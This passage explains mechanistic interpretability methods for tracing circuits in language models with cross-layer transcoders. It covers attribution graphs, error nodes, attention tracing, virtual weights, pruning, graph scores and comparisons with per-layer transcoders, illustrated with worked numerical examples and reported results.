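Both decoder vectors of $f_1$ contribute to its direct effect on the logit, which is $2\,(0.5 + 1) = 3$. Its indirect effect through $g$ appears in the graph as a path of two edges.

Researchers compute the edges with a backward pass, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes. The program treats attention patterns, normalization factors and feature activations as constants and runs backward from one target. It then multiplies the gradient at each earlier node by the vector that the node writes. One pass gives all the edges into one target, so the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of active features. For long prompts, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes start at the logits and trace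 only the most influential features further back.

Such linear graphs are older than CLTs. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) pointed out that transcoders and attention with fixed patterns form a strictly linear graph for a given input, without approximating any nonlinear function. Ameisen and colleagues added cross-layer features, error nodes and a pruning method based on the whole graph.

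### Errors and inactive features

An error node has outgoing edges but no incoming ones. If $f_1$ had the decoder vector $(0.4, 0)$, its edge to $g$ would be 0.8 and the error node in layer 1 would supply the missing 0.2. The edges would still add up to 2, but a tenth of the total would be unexplained.

Error nodes can dominate the graph when the text is unusual. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware written in scrambled letters, and the model refused. They found features related to refusal at the start of the answer but could not trace where these came from, because almost all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues also report many cases in which error nodes obscure the important circuits.

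The graph also leaves out inactive features. In the two-layer example, it has no node for $f_2$, although the pre-activation of $f_2$ was only 0.5 below its threshold. This matters when a feature's inactivity explains the output. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, features for well-known people and things suppress "can't answer" features. If the model invents an answer about someone unknown, it may be because something wrongly suppressed the "can't answer" features, but the graph shows neither those features nor their suppression.

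A researcher who suspects that a particular inactive feature matters can add it to the graph, but a large CLT has tens of millions of them. Ameisen and colleagues narrowed the search by comparing similar prompts, such as one about Michael Jordan and one about an invented "Michael Batkin", and looking at features active on at least one of them. They also suggest searching for features that would become active if one other feature were removed, though this would take many more experiments.

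### What fixed attention patterns leave out

An edge between two tokens shows what information attention moved, but not why a head attended to the earlier one, which is sometimes the most interesting part. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", and the model continued with "Sally". In the attribution graph, features for the first "Sally" led directly to the output "Sally". This shows that the model copied the name, but not how it picked that word out of the sentence.

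The likely explanation is induction, which researchers already knew from small models. An induction head attends to the word that followed an earlier occurrence of the current word, in this case the word after the first "Aunt". The graph doesn't show how the head matches the two occurrences, because it takes the attention pattern as given.

Attention patterns can be explained with features too. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use the fact that a head's score for a pair of tokens is a product of two vectors and a fixed matrix. One vector comes from the token that attends, called the query, and the other from the token it may attend to, called the key. If each vector is a sum of feature contributions, $x_q = \sum_i a_i d_i$ and $x_k = \sum_j b_j d_j$, the score splits into pairs:

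$$x_q^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_k = \sum_{i,j} a_i b_j \,\bigl(d_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, d_j\bigr).$$

Each term in the sum is the amount by which one feature at the query and one at the key together raise or lower the attention score, so a researcher can list the largest terms. The full expansion also has terms for biases and reconstruction errors.

On the "Aunt Sally" prompt, this revealed two steps. First, heads at "Sally" attended to the "Aunt" before it, mainly because features for first names at "Sally" matched features for titles at "Aunt", and copied the information that the previous word was "Aunt". Later, heads at the second "Aunt" attended back to "Sally", partly because it was a name and partly because it was an aunt's or uncle's name. When Kamath and colleagues reduced the features for aunts' and uncles' names at "Sally" in the relevant heads, the model stopped copying and predicted other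 typical names for aunts.

They had to change 3 to 10% of all heads for this. They suspect that when some heads stop attending to "Sally", others in later layers start attending to it. When they held the attention patterns of all other heads fixed, they needed to change fewer than half as many.

It is also hard to tell which heads produced a given edge. If a model has 16 heads in each layer, a vector that crosses 10 layers can pass through one of the heads, or none, at each layer. This gives $17^{10}$, or about two trillion, possible routes, and cross-layer features do not reduce that number.

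Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by using SAEs on the residual stream in every layer instead of a CLT. Each edge then crosses just one layer, and they can calculate each head's share separately. But an edge through an MLP block is again nonlinear and may hold only for the prompt being studied, a problem that transcoders had solved. They had also tried SAEs trained on attention outputs and transcoder-like replacements for attention, but both accumulated more error from layer to layer.

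The method has other gaps. A head may attend to one token only because the scores of all the others are low, and the method has no automatic way to find the features responsible for those low scores. On a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, Kamath and colleagues found heads that attended to "correct answer" features on the right option. They could not fully trace how the model had determined that the option was correct, because error nodes hid the information coming from other tokens. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents an interactive tool for studying individual attention heads.

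### Virtual weights

An attribution graph covers one prompt. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues call such graphs "execution traces", because a graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39 but does not directly show how it adds any two numbers. For a more general picture, a researcher can drop the activation from the edge formula and keep only the route along the residual stream, which needs no attention pattern:

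$$V_{st} = \Bigl(\sum_{\ell=\ell_s}^{\ell_t-1} w_s^{\ell_s\to\ell}\Bigr)\cdot e_t .$$

This is the virtual weight from $s$ to $t$, and it is the same for every prompt. The virtual weight from $f_1$ to $g$ is $(0.5, 0)\cdot(1, -1) = 0.5$. Multiplying it by $f_1$'s activation of 2 gives the edge of 1 in the graph.

Most virtual weights mean little, however. Millions of features share a residual stream with a few thousand entries, so almost every pair of features has a nonzero weight. Suppose 500,000 earlier features each wrote in a random direction in a stream with 2,048 entries, and all vectors had length 1. Their weights to a given later feature would typically be about 0.02, but a few would exceed 0.1 by chance. Even a large weight has no effect on the model if the two features are never active on the same text, a problem Ameisen and colleagues call interference.

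They found signs of interference in their 18-layer model. One feature promotes names of games, but many of its largest virtual weights connected it to features with no obvious connection to games. They also took 1,000 features active on addition problems and compared all their connections with activations on about 150 million tokens. Even among the most extreme positive weights, beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that were never active together. Some of these pairs might be active together on rarer text, so the test does not prove interference. Negative weights are even harder to judge, because a strong negative weight can itself keep the target feature inactive.

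One remedy is to look only at features that are active on a narrow task, such as addition. Another is to weight each connection by how often and how strongly both features are active together. Ameisen and colleagues call this target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA):

$$V_{st}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_s\,a_t]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\,V_{st}.$$

The fraction is the source's average activation on tokens where the target is active, with more weight on tokens where the target activates strongly. A simpler version weights all these tokens equally, but weak activations are often polysemantic.

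Suppose a target has an activation of 1 on 100 tokens and is inactive on all others. The table compares three possible sources.

| Source | Virtual weight | Activity on the target's 100 tokens | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | Never active | 0 |
| B | 0.10 | Activation 4 on 80 tokens | 0.32 |
| C | 0.01 | Activation 40 on all 100 tokens | 0.40 |

Source A has by far the largest virtual weight, but TWERA removes it. For the game feature, Ameisen and colleagues found that ranking connections by TWERA dropped many unrelated ones and kept sensible ones, such as a link to a feature for ultimate frisbee.

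Source C ranks first despite its tiny virtual weight because it is strongly active whenever the target is. Ameisen and colleagues observed this in practice, which suggests TWERA partly measures which features occur together, not only how they affect each other. TWERA also misses inhibition. A source that always silences its target is never active with it, so its TWERA is zero no matter how negative its virtual weight is. TWERA covers only the residual stream, so it leaves out everything attention moves between tokens.

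### Training the links to be sparse

Instead of filtering the links afterwards, Jacob Drori tried to train a CLT with only a few of them. In an ordinary CLT, a feature's pre-activation is a sum of small contributions from a great many earlier features. Drori's version has a mask for each pair of layers, with a 1 or a 0 for every link:

$$\tilde{V}_{st} = M_{st}\,V_{st}, \qquad M_{st}\in\{0, 1\}.$$

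The mask and the features are trained together, with a penalty that pushes the mask's entries towards zero. The mask is the same for all inputs, so two features are either always connected or never connected. Negative links can survive, so this approach can represent inhibition, which TWERA does not capture. Drori also included SAEs for the attention outputs, so some links can run through attention heads. The attention patterns still come from the original model.

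Each training step runs the dictionaries twice. In the first run, they read the original model's activations, as in ordinary CLT training. In the second, each feature receives input only through its remaining links. Training on the second run alone might produce a network that reaches the right outputs by different steps, so the loss also rewards agreement between the two runs.

Drori tested the method on Pythia-70M, a research model with six layers. Adding links improved reconstruction only up to a point, because errors accumulate from layer to layer in the second run even if the mask removes nothing. In a version with a median of about 100 links per feature, many features and links seemed to make sense. But most of the features Drori examined still had too many links to check them all, and Drori doubted that they revealed much more than the largest virtual weights of an ordinary dictionary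 would.

Many features also died in training, though about as many died in dictionaries that Drori trained without masks. Scaling up would also be difficult, because with 32,768 features per layer, the mask for a single pair of layers has more than a billion entries. The way dictionaries divide up concepts may be a deeper problem. If a dictionary has separate features for elephants, lizards and cats but none for animals, a later feature that responds to animals needs a link to each of those features.

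### Influence and pruning

Even for a short prompt, an attribution graph can have millions of edges. To reduce it, Ameisen and colleagues estimate how much each node affects the output along all paths. They first divide the absolute value of each edge by the sum of the absolute values of all edges into the same target. This gives a matrix $\hat{A}$ in which the inputs to each node add up to 1. In the two-layer example, the input's share of the logit is $3/7.5 = 0.4$, $f_1$'s is 0.4, $g$'s is about 0.13 and the error's is about 0.07.

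The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. The matrix $\hat{A}$ contains all paths of one edge, $\hat{A}^2$ all paths of two edges, and so on. Their sum is the influence matrix:

$$B = \hat{A} + \hat{A}^2 + \hat{A}^3 + \cdots = (I - \hat{A})^{-1} - I .$$

The sum ends after finitely many terms because no path in the graph returns to its start. The row of $B$ for the logit gives each node's influence on that logit. When the graph includes several output tokens, Ameisen and colleagues average the tokens' rows, weighted by probability.

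| Node | Direct share of the logit | Influence over all paths |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.40 | 0.93 |
| $f_1$ | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| $g$ | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Error in layer 2 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Feature $f_1$ gains 0.07 because it supplies half the input to $g$. The input gains far more, since it also determines $f_1$.

Because it is computed from absolute values, influence measures how much a node is involved but not whether it helped or hindered the result. If one feature adds 5 to a target and another subtracts 4, the target receives only 1, but the two features count for 5/9 and 4/9 of its input. A researcher has to check the original edges to see the sign of each effect.

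Pruning first keeps the smallest set of nodes that holds a chosen share of the total influence, by default 80%. In the example, the input and $f_1$ hold 1.4 of the total influence of 1.6, so this step would remove $g$ and the error. Pruning then scores each remaining edge by multiplying its share of its target's input by the target's influence, and keeps the strongest edges that together hold 98% of the total score. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* uses the same two thresholds, while *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* keeps 95% of the edge effect.

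With the default settings, Ameisen and colleagues typically keep about a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges. They admit the thresholds are arbitrary. On one prompt about an acronym, a threshold of 95% left 236 nodes, 80% left 55, and 70% left 27.

Even a pruned graph often has hundreds of nodes, so researchers group similar features by hand into what Ameisen and colleagues call supernodes. For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the model continues with "DAG", three features were active on the word "Digital", each responding to different spellings or contexts. Only the word's first letter matters here, so the three can form one supernode. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method worked for every case. The grouping depends on the researcher's judgement and can hide differences between the features.

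### Replacement and completeness scores

The replacement score follows from the influence matrix. All influence on the output starts either at the prompt's tokens or at error nodes, and the score is the tokens' share. With $t$ for the output token,

$$\text{replacement} = \frac{\sum_{\text{embeddings}} B_{t,s}}{\sum_{\text{embeddings}} B_{t,s} + \sum_{\text{errors}} B_{t,s}} .$$

In the example, this is $0.93/(0.93 + 0.07) = 0.93$. Error nodes have no inputs, so any path that starts at a token passes only through features.

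The completeness score looks at one step at a time. For each node, it takes the share of the direct input that does not come from errors, then averages these shares, weighted by each node's influence on the output. Features $f_1$ and $g$ receive nothing from errors, so their shares are 1, and the logit's share is 0.93. If the logit itself has a weight of 1, the score is

$$\frac{0.47\times 1 + 0.13\times 1 + 1\times 0.93}{0.47 + 0.13 + 1} \approx 0.96 .$$

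The difference between the scores grows with path length. If every node in a chain gets 90% of its input from the node before it and 10% from an error, the completeness score is 0.9 for a chain of any length. The replacement score is $0.9^2 = 0.81$ after two steps and $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$ after five. A dictionary that produces shorter paths can therefore have a higher replacement score even if the share of input from errors is no smaller at each step. This matters when comparing CLTs with per-layer transcoders.

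The scores also work for other dictionaries. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) applies them to SAE features in 300 conversations of up to six turns.

Nodes removed by pruning have to count as errors, so Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues add each removed node's output to the error node at the same layer and position. Removing $g$ from the example would raise the error's contribution to the logit from 0.5 to 1.5 and lower the replacement score from 0.93 to 0.80.

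Training a sparser transcoder and pruning harder both make the graph smaller. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues found that combining the two gives the best replacement score for a given graph size. They recommend training with 5 to 10 times as many active features per token as the final graph should have, then pruning the excess.

They also found that a lower reconstruction error does not always mean a higher replacement score. Linear skip connections reduced the error of their transcoders but in most cases also lowered the replacement score. A skip connection passes on everything in its input, including errors from earlier layers. All of that counts toward a lower reconstruction error, but only the part that comes from features counts toward the replacement score.

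A high replacement score does not mean that people can understand the graph. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* notes that a graph built from all of a model's own MLP neurons has a replacement score of 1.0. The neurons reproduce the MLP outputs exactly, but that doesn't make them easier to interpret. The score is informative only alongside the number of active features and some check of whether those features make sense.

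## Cross-layer and per-layer dictionaries compared by measurement

A CLT has several times as many weights as a set of per-layer transcoders with the same number of features. The case for using the extra weights depends on how much they improve the reconstructions and the graphs.

### Error, sparsity and matching outputs

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs of several sizes, starting at 300,000 features. The table describes the largest one for each model, with L0 counted over all layers.

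| Model | Features | Training tokens | Normalized reconstruction error | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer research model | 10 million | About 3 billion | About 11.5% | 88 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | About 16 billion | 21.7% | 235 |

The research model has no MLP in its first layer, so its CLT covers 17 layers, with about five features active per token in each. The CLT for Haiku has three times as many features in total and nearly three times as many active per token, but its error is almost twice as high. Ameisen and colleagues attribute such errors partly to dictionaries that are too small to have a feature for every concept the model may represent.

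Larger CLTs did better on both models. On the research model, error fell while L0 stayed about the same, and on Haiku both fell. The larger CLTs also trained for longer, so these results don't separate the effect of size from the effect of longer training.

When the largest CLT for the research model replaced the MLPs, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues sampled these prompts from a public text collection and kept only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which excludes tokens that are nearly certain from the context. The 50% therefore applies to moderately hard tokens, and the score on ordinary text could be quite different.

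The best CLT for GPT-2 small in Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* gave similar results, with an L0 of 79 and a token accuracy of 59%. It has only about 590,000 features, but GPT-2 small is also much simpler to imitate than Haiku.

Ameisen and colleagues compared their CLTs on the research model with a set of per-layer transcoders that had the same total number of features. They also compared them with the model's own neurons, setting every neuron activation below some threshold to zero. With a threshold of zero or lower, many neurons are active and few are easy to interpret. A higher threshold leaves fewer and more interpretable activations, but makes the MLP outputs less accurate.

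CLTs matched the model's next token more often than per-layer transcoders did. They also had lower reconstruction error at a given sparsity and scored better on two automated interpretability tests, in which a language model judges the features. Both kinds of transcoder did much better than the model's neurons at every threshold.

Scores on these tests rose with the size of the CLT, but larger CLTs also tend to have narrower features, which is called feature splitting. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. The features also became less general as the CLT grew. Each narrow feature may be easy to interpret, but a researcher who wants to know how the model produces "during" has to find them all and group them by hand.

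### Why paths get shorter

The clearest advantage of CLTs is shorter paths from the prompt to the output. Ameisen and colleagues measure this by how much of the prompt's influence on the output arrives along paths of one edge, two edges, and so on.

In the two-layer example from earlier, the CLT has a feature $f_1$ that writes to both layers. Per-layer transcoders need the extra feature $h$ to supply what $f_1$ wrote to layer 2, so part of the influence that went from the input through $f_1$ to the logit now goes through $f_1$ and then $h$.

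| Path length | Influence with the CLT | Influence with per-layer transcoders |
|---|---|---|
| 1 edge | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 edges | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 3 edges | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Average length | 1.64 | 1.74 |

The difference is small here because a second layer allows only one extra step. In a real model it can be much larger. For one prompt, an analogy about capital cities, the average path length was 2.3 with the 10-million-feature CLT and 3.7 with per-layer transcoders of the same size. Each figure comes from a single graph, but Ameisen and colleagues also plotted path lengths averaged over a set of ordinary text prompts. They consider shorter paths one of the most important advantages of CLTs.

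Much of the reduction comes from replacing chains of amplification, in which similar features activate one another in successive layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the CLT replaced the seven-step chain of Copenhagen features with features in layer 1, whose decoder vectors for later layers supply the output of the rest of the chain.

Such chains are useful because the residual stream grows across layers, and normalization then shrinks whatever later layers do not write again. Heimersheim and Turner suggested that this growth lets layers add new information without having to erase the old.

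For example, suppose the stream becomes 10% longer at every layer, and an early MLP writes a vector $v$. If no later MLP adds to it, then after seven layers it is only about half as large relative to the stream, because $1.1^7 \approx 1.95$. To keep its relative size constant, the next seven MLPs must write

$$0.1v,\quad 0.11v,\quad 0.121v,\quad \dots,\quad 0.177v,$$

which adds up to about $0.95v$. Per-layer transcoders need a feature in each of the seven layers for this. A CLT needs only the first feature, with these seven vectors as its later decoder vectors. A CLT feature writes to all its layers in fixed proportions, which suits this case well, since the required amounts depend only on how fast the stream grows.

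However, the Copenhagen chain in the per-layer graph was not just repetition, because Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature and the two concepts then reinforced each other from layer to layer. The CLT graph does not show this interaction. Ameisen and colleagues point out that if the model really works this way, the CLT graph is wrong about the mechanism, so a short path is not an advantage in itself.

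### Completeness and replacement scores

Shorter paths also help explain why CLTs have better graph scores. Ameisen and colleagues give scores for two graphs of a single prompt, in which the next word is "telephone", using dictionaries with 10 million features each.

| Dictionary | Completeness score | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| CLT | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

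The completeness scores are almost equal, so errors supply about the same share of the input at a typical step. The replacement scores are far apart because they fall with every step of a path. If all $n$ steps have the same completeness $c$, the score is $c^n$, which gives

$$n_{\text{CLT}} = \frac{\ln 0.61}{\ln 0.80} \approx 2.2, \qquad n_{\text{PLT}} = \frac{\ln 0.37}{\ln 0.78} \approx 4.0 .$$

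This estimate is rough, because real graphs contain paths of many lengths and completeness varies between nodes. But it is close to the path lengths of 2.3 and 3.7 for the analogy about capitals. It also suggests that path length accounts for most of the gap, since four steps at the CLT's completeness of 0.80 would still give a replacement score of only 0.41.

The CLT's higher replacement score is useful to someone tracing an answer back to the prompt, but it is weaker evidence that the CLT describes any particular MLP better.

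Averaged over 260 prompts, switching from per-layer transcoders to a CLT also improved the graph scores, and by more than any other change to the method. Adding features helped a lot too, but the gains shrank as the dictionaries grew.

### Comparisons at equal size and equal cost

Comparing dictionaries with the same number of features favours CLTs, which have more weights. With 17 MLP layers to cover, the 10-million-feature CLT has five times as many as the per-layer transcoders and takes about five times as much computation to train on the same tokens.

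Ameisen and colleagues also compared CLTs with per-layer transcoders at a fixed amount of training compute. CLTs did better on some measures and about equally well on others, because they need far fewer features for a given level of performance. The comparison did not use sparse kernels, which should help CLTs more. They conclude that, for the same compute, CLTs are at least as useful for understanding circuits, and probably more useful. They add that other groups may find per-layer transcoders easier to build and can still get interesting results from them.

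In 2025, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues compared cross-layer and per-layer dictionaries with roughly equal numbers of weights on GPT-2 small. Some of the group had helped develop CLTs, so the comparison was not fully independent. They trained every dictionary on 100 million tokens and measured replacement scores on 260 prompts.

| Dictionary | Features per layer | Replacement score at a given sparsity |
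|---|---|---|
| CLT | 32,768 | Generally the highest |
| Per-layer transcoders | 131,072 | Lower, but "not dramatically worse" |
| Incremental CLT | 98,304 | Similar to per-layer transcoders |
| Incremental CLT with skip connection | 98,304 | Similar to CLTs |

On GPT-2 small, the CLT did better with a quarter as many features as the per-layer transcoders, which had about 7% more weights in total. The weight totals were this close because the model has 12 layers, so each CLT feature has 7.5 vectors on average. The CLT's advantage was clearest at a few hundred or fewer active features per token, the range that matters for readable graphs. CLTs also did better on Llama 3.2 1B.

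The incremental CLT was an attempt to get the same benefit with fewer weights. Features with the same index in different layers share one decoder vector for each target layer:

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell} \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} a^{\ell'}.$$

This needs only one decoder matrix per layer, as with per-layer transcoders. For example, feature 7 of layer 3 and feature 7 of layer 5 write the same vector to layer 9, and their combined output is that vector times the sum of their activations. The dictionary also takes no more arithmetic to run than per-layer transcoders with the same number of features, because the program can keep a running sum of the activations.

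Sharing removed the CLT's advantage, but adding a linear skip connection restored it. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues had not yet worked out why. They also tried giving each feature a single decoder vector for all layers. That version worked well only with an adjustable scale and offset for every target layer, and even then it did no better than the incremental CLT.

Per-layer transcoders with skip connections test the idea that CLTs do better because MLPs pass old features on linearly. Skip connections in later layers read what a feature has written and add to those layers' predicted MLP outputs. This gives the feature the equivalent of cross-layer decoder vectors without extra decoders.

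On GPT-2, these transcoders were no real improvement on ordinary per-layer ones. On Llama, they helped somewhat, but less than a CLT. This is evidence that linear passing-on is not the whole explanation, though skip connections also pass on errors, which may hide part of its effect.

### Where the cross-layer advantage is small

Chatzoudis and colleagues found little difference between the two kinds of transcoder in CLIP ViT-B/32, a 12-layer transformer that classifies an image by comparing it with short text descriptions. Most of the model's tokens represent patches of the image. One class token collects information from the patches, and the model uses that token's final vector to classify the image.

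Both dictionaries used TopK with 128 active features per token in each layer. Their predictions then replaced the MLP outputs, with errors left to build up from layer to layer. The table gives classification accuracy in percent on three image collections. Where there are two numbers, the first is for per-layer transcoders and the second for the CLT.

| MLP outputs replaced | CIFAR-100 | COCO | ImageNet-100 |
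|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.65 | 43.12 | 80.42 |
| All layers, class token only | 61.40 / 61.74 | 43.22 / 43.36 | 80.46 / 80.86 |
| Last five layers, all tokens | 61.10 / 62.08 | 42.96 / 43.10 | 80.02 / 80.44 |
| All layers, all tokens | 53.89 / 51.12 | 39.54 / 39.12 | 70.10 / 68.90 |

The CLT led by less than one percentage point in the second and third rows. In the last row, which is the hardest test, the per-layer transcoders did better on all three collections, by 2.8 points on CIFAR-100. A CLT for 12 layers also has nearly four times as many weights as per-layer transcoders with the same number of features.

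A likely reason is that the CLT's predictions for image patches rely mostly on features from the same layer, so the additional decoders add little. Errors may also spread differently, because a wrong activation in an early layer of a CLT directly affects the predictions for all later layers and also changes the input to later encoders.

The results do not contradict those for language models, because Chatzoudis and colleagues measured accuracy and did not compare path lengths or replacement scores. Accuracy depends only on whether the final label is right, so dictionaries with the same accuracy could still give very different graphs. The researchers preferred the CLT for the rest of their study because its decoders show which layers contribute to each prediction.

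Local replacement models built from CLTs also had no clear advantage in predicting the effects of a change inside the research model. Ameisen and colleagues altered a feature's activation in the research model and in each local replacement model, then compared the resulting changes. The directions of the changes agreed about equally well for both kinds of transcoder. One layer after the change, the per-layer transcoders had the smaller error. Over several layers, errors grew slightly faster in the largest per-layer transcoders than in the CLT, perhaps because the CLT's shorter paths have fewer steps at which errors can build up.

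### Comparisons with other methods

Reconstruction error is a poor basis for comparing transcoders with SAEs, because an SAE trained on an MLP's output reads the same vector it has to reproduce. A transcoder has to predict that output from the MLP's input, so reaching the same error at the same sparsity is harder. In the blind test by Dunefsky and colleagues, transcoder features were about as interpretable as SAE features.

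Because an SAE has as many weights as a per-layer transcoder of the same size, Ameisen and colleagues presume that CLTs are also at least as cost-effective as SAEs trained on each layer.

A newer method, from *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026), splits a model's weight matrices into many simple parts instead of using dictionaries of activations. Only a few of these parts should be necessary for any given input. To test this, training removes the others in whatever combination damages the output most and penalizes any damage. Because the parts add up to the model's weights, a researcher can edit the model by changing the parts.

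Bushnaq and colleagues tested their method on a language model with 67 million parameters. They report a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction than per-layer transcoders or CLTs achieve under standard training. The parts were about as interpretable as transcoder features and showed less feature splitting. However, the researchers were testing their own method, and they used only one very small model. Because that model has four layers, a CLT feature can replace a chain of at most four features, so CLTs had little chance to benefit from merging long chains.

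## What the features show about information flow across depth

A CLT shows where each feature reads and writes, but it can't settle where the model itself computes something. Suppose a "Texas" feature reads at layer 10 and writes to layer 12. Then the residual stream at layer 10 already holds enough information to identify Texas, and the MLP in layer 12 tends to write a certain vector when the feature is active. The model may have identified Texas in layer 6 and left the result in the stream, or it may identify Texas only in layer 12, using the same information that the feature read at layer 10.

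### Where features write

The lengths of a feature's decoder vectors show how strongly it writes to each layer, and they can be measured without a prompt. Ameisen and colleagues found that some features in their CLTs write mainly to one or a few layers, while others write strongly all the way to the last layer. Most fall in between.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski put a number on this. For a feature that reads at layer $\ell$, they calculate the share of its squared decoder length that goes to later layers:

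$$r = \frac{\sum_{\ell'>\ell}\|w^{\ell\to\ell'}\|^2}{\sum_{\ell'\ge\ell}\|w^{\ell\to\ell'}\|^2}.$$

In the two-layer example, $f_1$ has decoder vectors $(0.5, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, with squared lengths of 0.25 and 1, so its share is $1/(0.25 + 1) = 0.8$.

They measured this share in the open CLTs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B and compared each feature's encoder vector with the neurons of the MLP at its reading layer. Both models have gated MLPs, in which a neuron multiplies two readings of the stream:

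$$n_i = \sigma(p_i\cdot x)\,(q_i\cdot x).$$

When the neuron is strongly active, this is roughly a plain product, which can be rewritten as

$$(p_i\cdot x)(q_i\cdot x) = \tfrac14\Bigl[\bigl((q_i+p_i)\cdot x\bigr)^2-\bigl((q_i-p_i)\cdot x\bigr)^2\Bigr].$$

The neuron is therefore strongly positive when $x$ lies along $q_i+p_i$ and strongly negative when $x$ lies along $q_i-p_i$. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat these two directions as the neuron's encoder vectors.

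The more a feature's encoder vector resembled a neuron's, the smaller the share of the feature's writing that went to later layers. The correlation was negative in every layer examined, ranging from −0.59 to −0.93. Features unlike any neuron generally had a share above 0.8. Late layers also had a distinct group of features with neuron-like encoder vectors and a share of around 0.5.

A feature that wrote equally to every layer available to it would often have a share above 0.8, so a share of 0.8 is not necessarily high. The table gives the share such a feature would have at the layers in Shabalin and Piotrowski's plots.

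| Model | Reading layer | Layers the feature can write to | Share for later layers if it writes equally to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 1st | 26 | 0.96 |
| | 7th | 20 | 0.95 |
| | 13th | 14 | 0.93 |
| | 19th | 8 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1st | 16 | 0.94 |
| | 5th | 12 | 0.92 |
| | 9th | 8 | 0.88 |
| | 13th | 4 | 0.75 |

So the neuron-like group is the unusual one. At the 19th layer of Gemma, a share of 0.5 means that a feature's own layer gets half of the squared length, four times what it would get if the feature wrote equally to each layer. The growth of the residual stream may also partly explain why the vectors for later layers are longer.

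The length of a decoder vector also doesn't capture its direction. A feature with the decoder vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$ doubles its signal in the second layer, and one with $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$ erases it, but both have a share of 0.5.

Shabalin and Piotrowski think their result suggests that cross-layer connections are not faithful to what the model computes, though they call the investigation preliminary. Cross-layer superposition would produce much the same pattern. If neurons in five layers jointly compute one thing, a feature that stands for all of them need not resemble any one neuron, and it has to write to all five layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared only encoder vectors, and only with neurons at the reading layer. Comparing the decoder vector for each later layer with that layer's neurons would better test whether the cross-layer connections correspond to anything in the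 model.

### Features that recur when training is repeated

A neuron belongs to one layer of the model, so if a transcoder feature closely matches a neuron, that neuron's layer is evidence of where the model does the computation. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined such matches in much more detail, but only with per-layer transcoders, and they do not claim that the results carry over to CLTs.

A neuron feature is one whose encoder and decoder vectors both closely match the same neuron, with a cosine similarity above about 0.6 or 0.7. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for vectors at right angles.) Across 13 open per-layer transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, neuron features made up a small share of most dictionaries but a large share of feature activations. In the late layers of Gemma 3, they accounted for 58% of activations in the 1-billion-parameter model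 and 83% in the 27-billion-parameter model. They were rare in early layers. In Gemma 3 4B, their share of activations rose from near zero to over half by the middle of the model.

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B to see which features reliably appear when only the random starting weights differ. They counted a feature as recurring if the other transcoder in the pair had a feature with similar encoder and decoder vectors.

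| Features in the dictionary | Recurring features | Neuron features | Both | Neuron features as a share of recurring ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 78% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 10,200 | 9,600 | 74% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 | 67% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 | 62% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 48% |

About nine in ten of the features that match neurons recurred at every dictionary size, but most other features did not. In the smaller dictionaries, most recurring features matched neurons. In the largest, only about 2% of all features recurred, and just under half of those matched neurons.

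Neuron features also accounted for nearly all of the similarity between how the transcoder and the MLP respond to small changes in their input. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP, which describe how each output entry changes with each input entry. The cosine similarity was about 0.3 for the whole transcoder, about the same for neuron features alone, and only about 0.05 for the remaining features.

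The remaining features may still be useful. Transcoders had features for particular two-word phrases in about three quarters of the cases tested, while individual neurons had almost none. Some of the instability may also come from the training method. Many features that didn't match a neuron stayed close to their random starting vectors with TopK, but with JumpReLU most live features moved well away from theirs, and a substantial number recurred without matching a neuron.

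The open question for CLTs is whether features that write to much later layers recur when the CLT is trained from different initial weights. If they don't, their decoder profiles reflect one training run more than the language model.

### Adding 36 and 59

Small-number addition is a good case for tracing information through depth because a researcher can check every feature on every problem. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku all 10,000 addition problems using two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which problems activated each feature at the equals sign. A feature for sums near some value appears as a diagonal band, and a feature for particular last digits appears as a regular grid.

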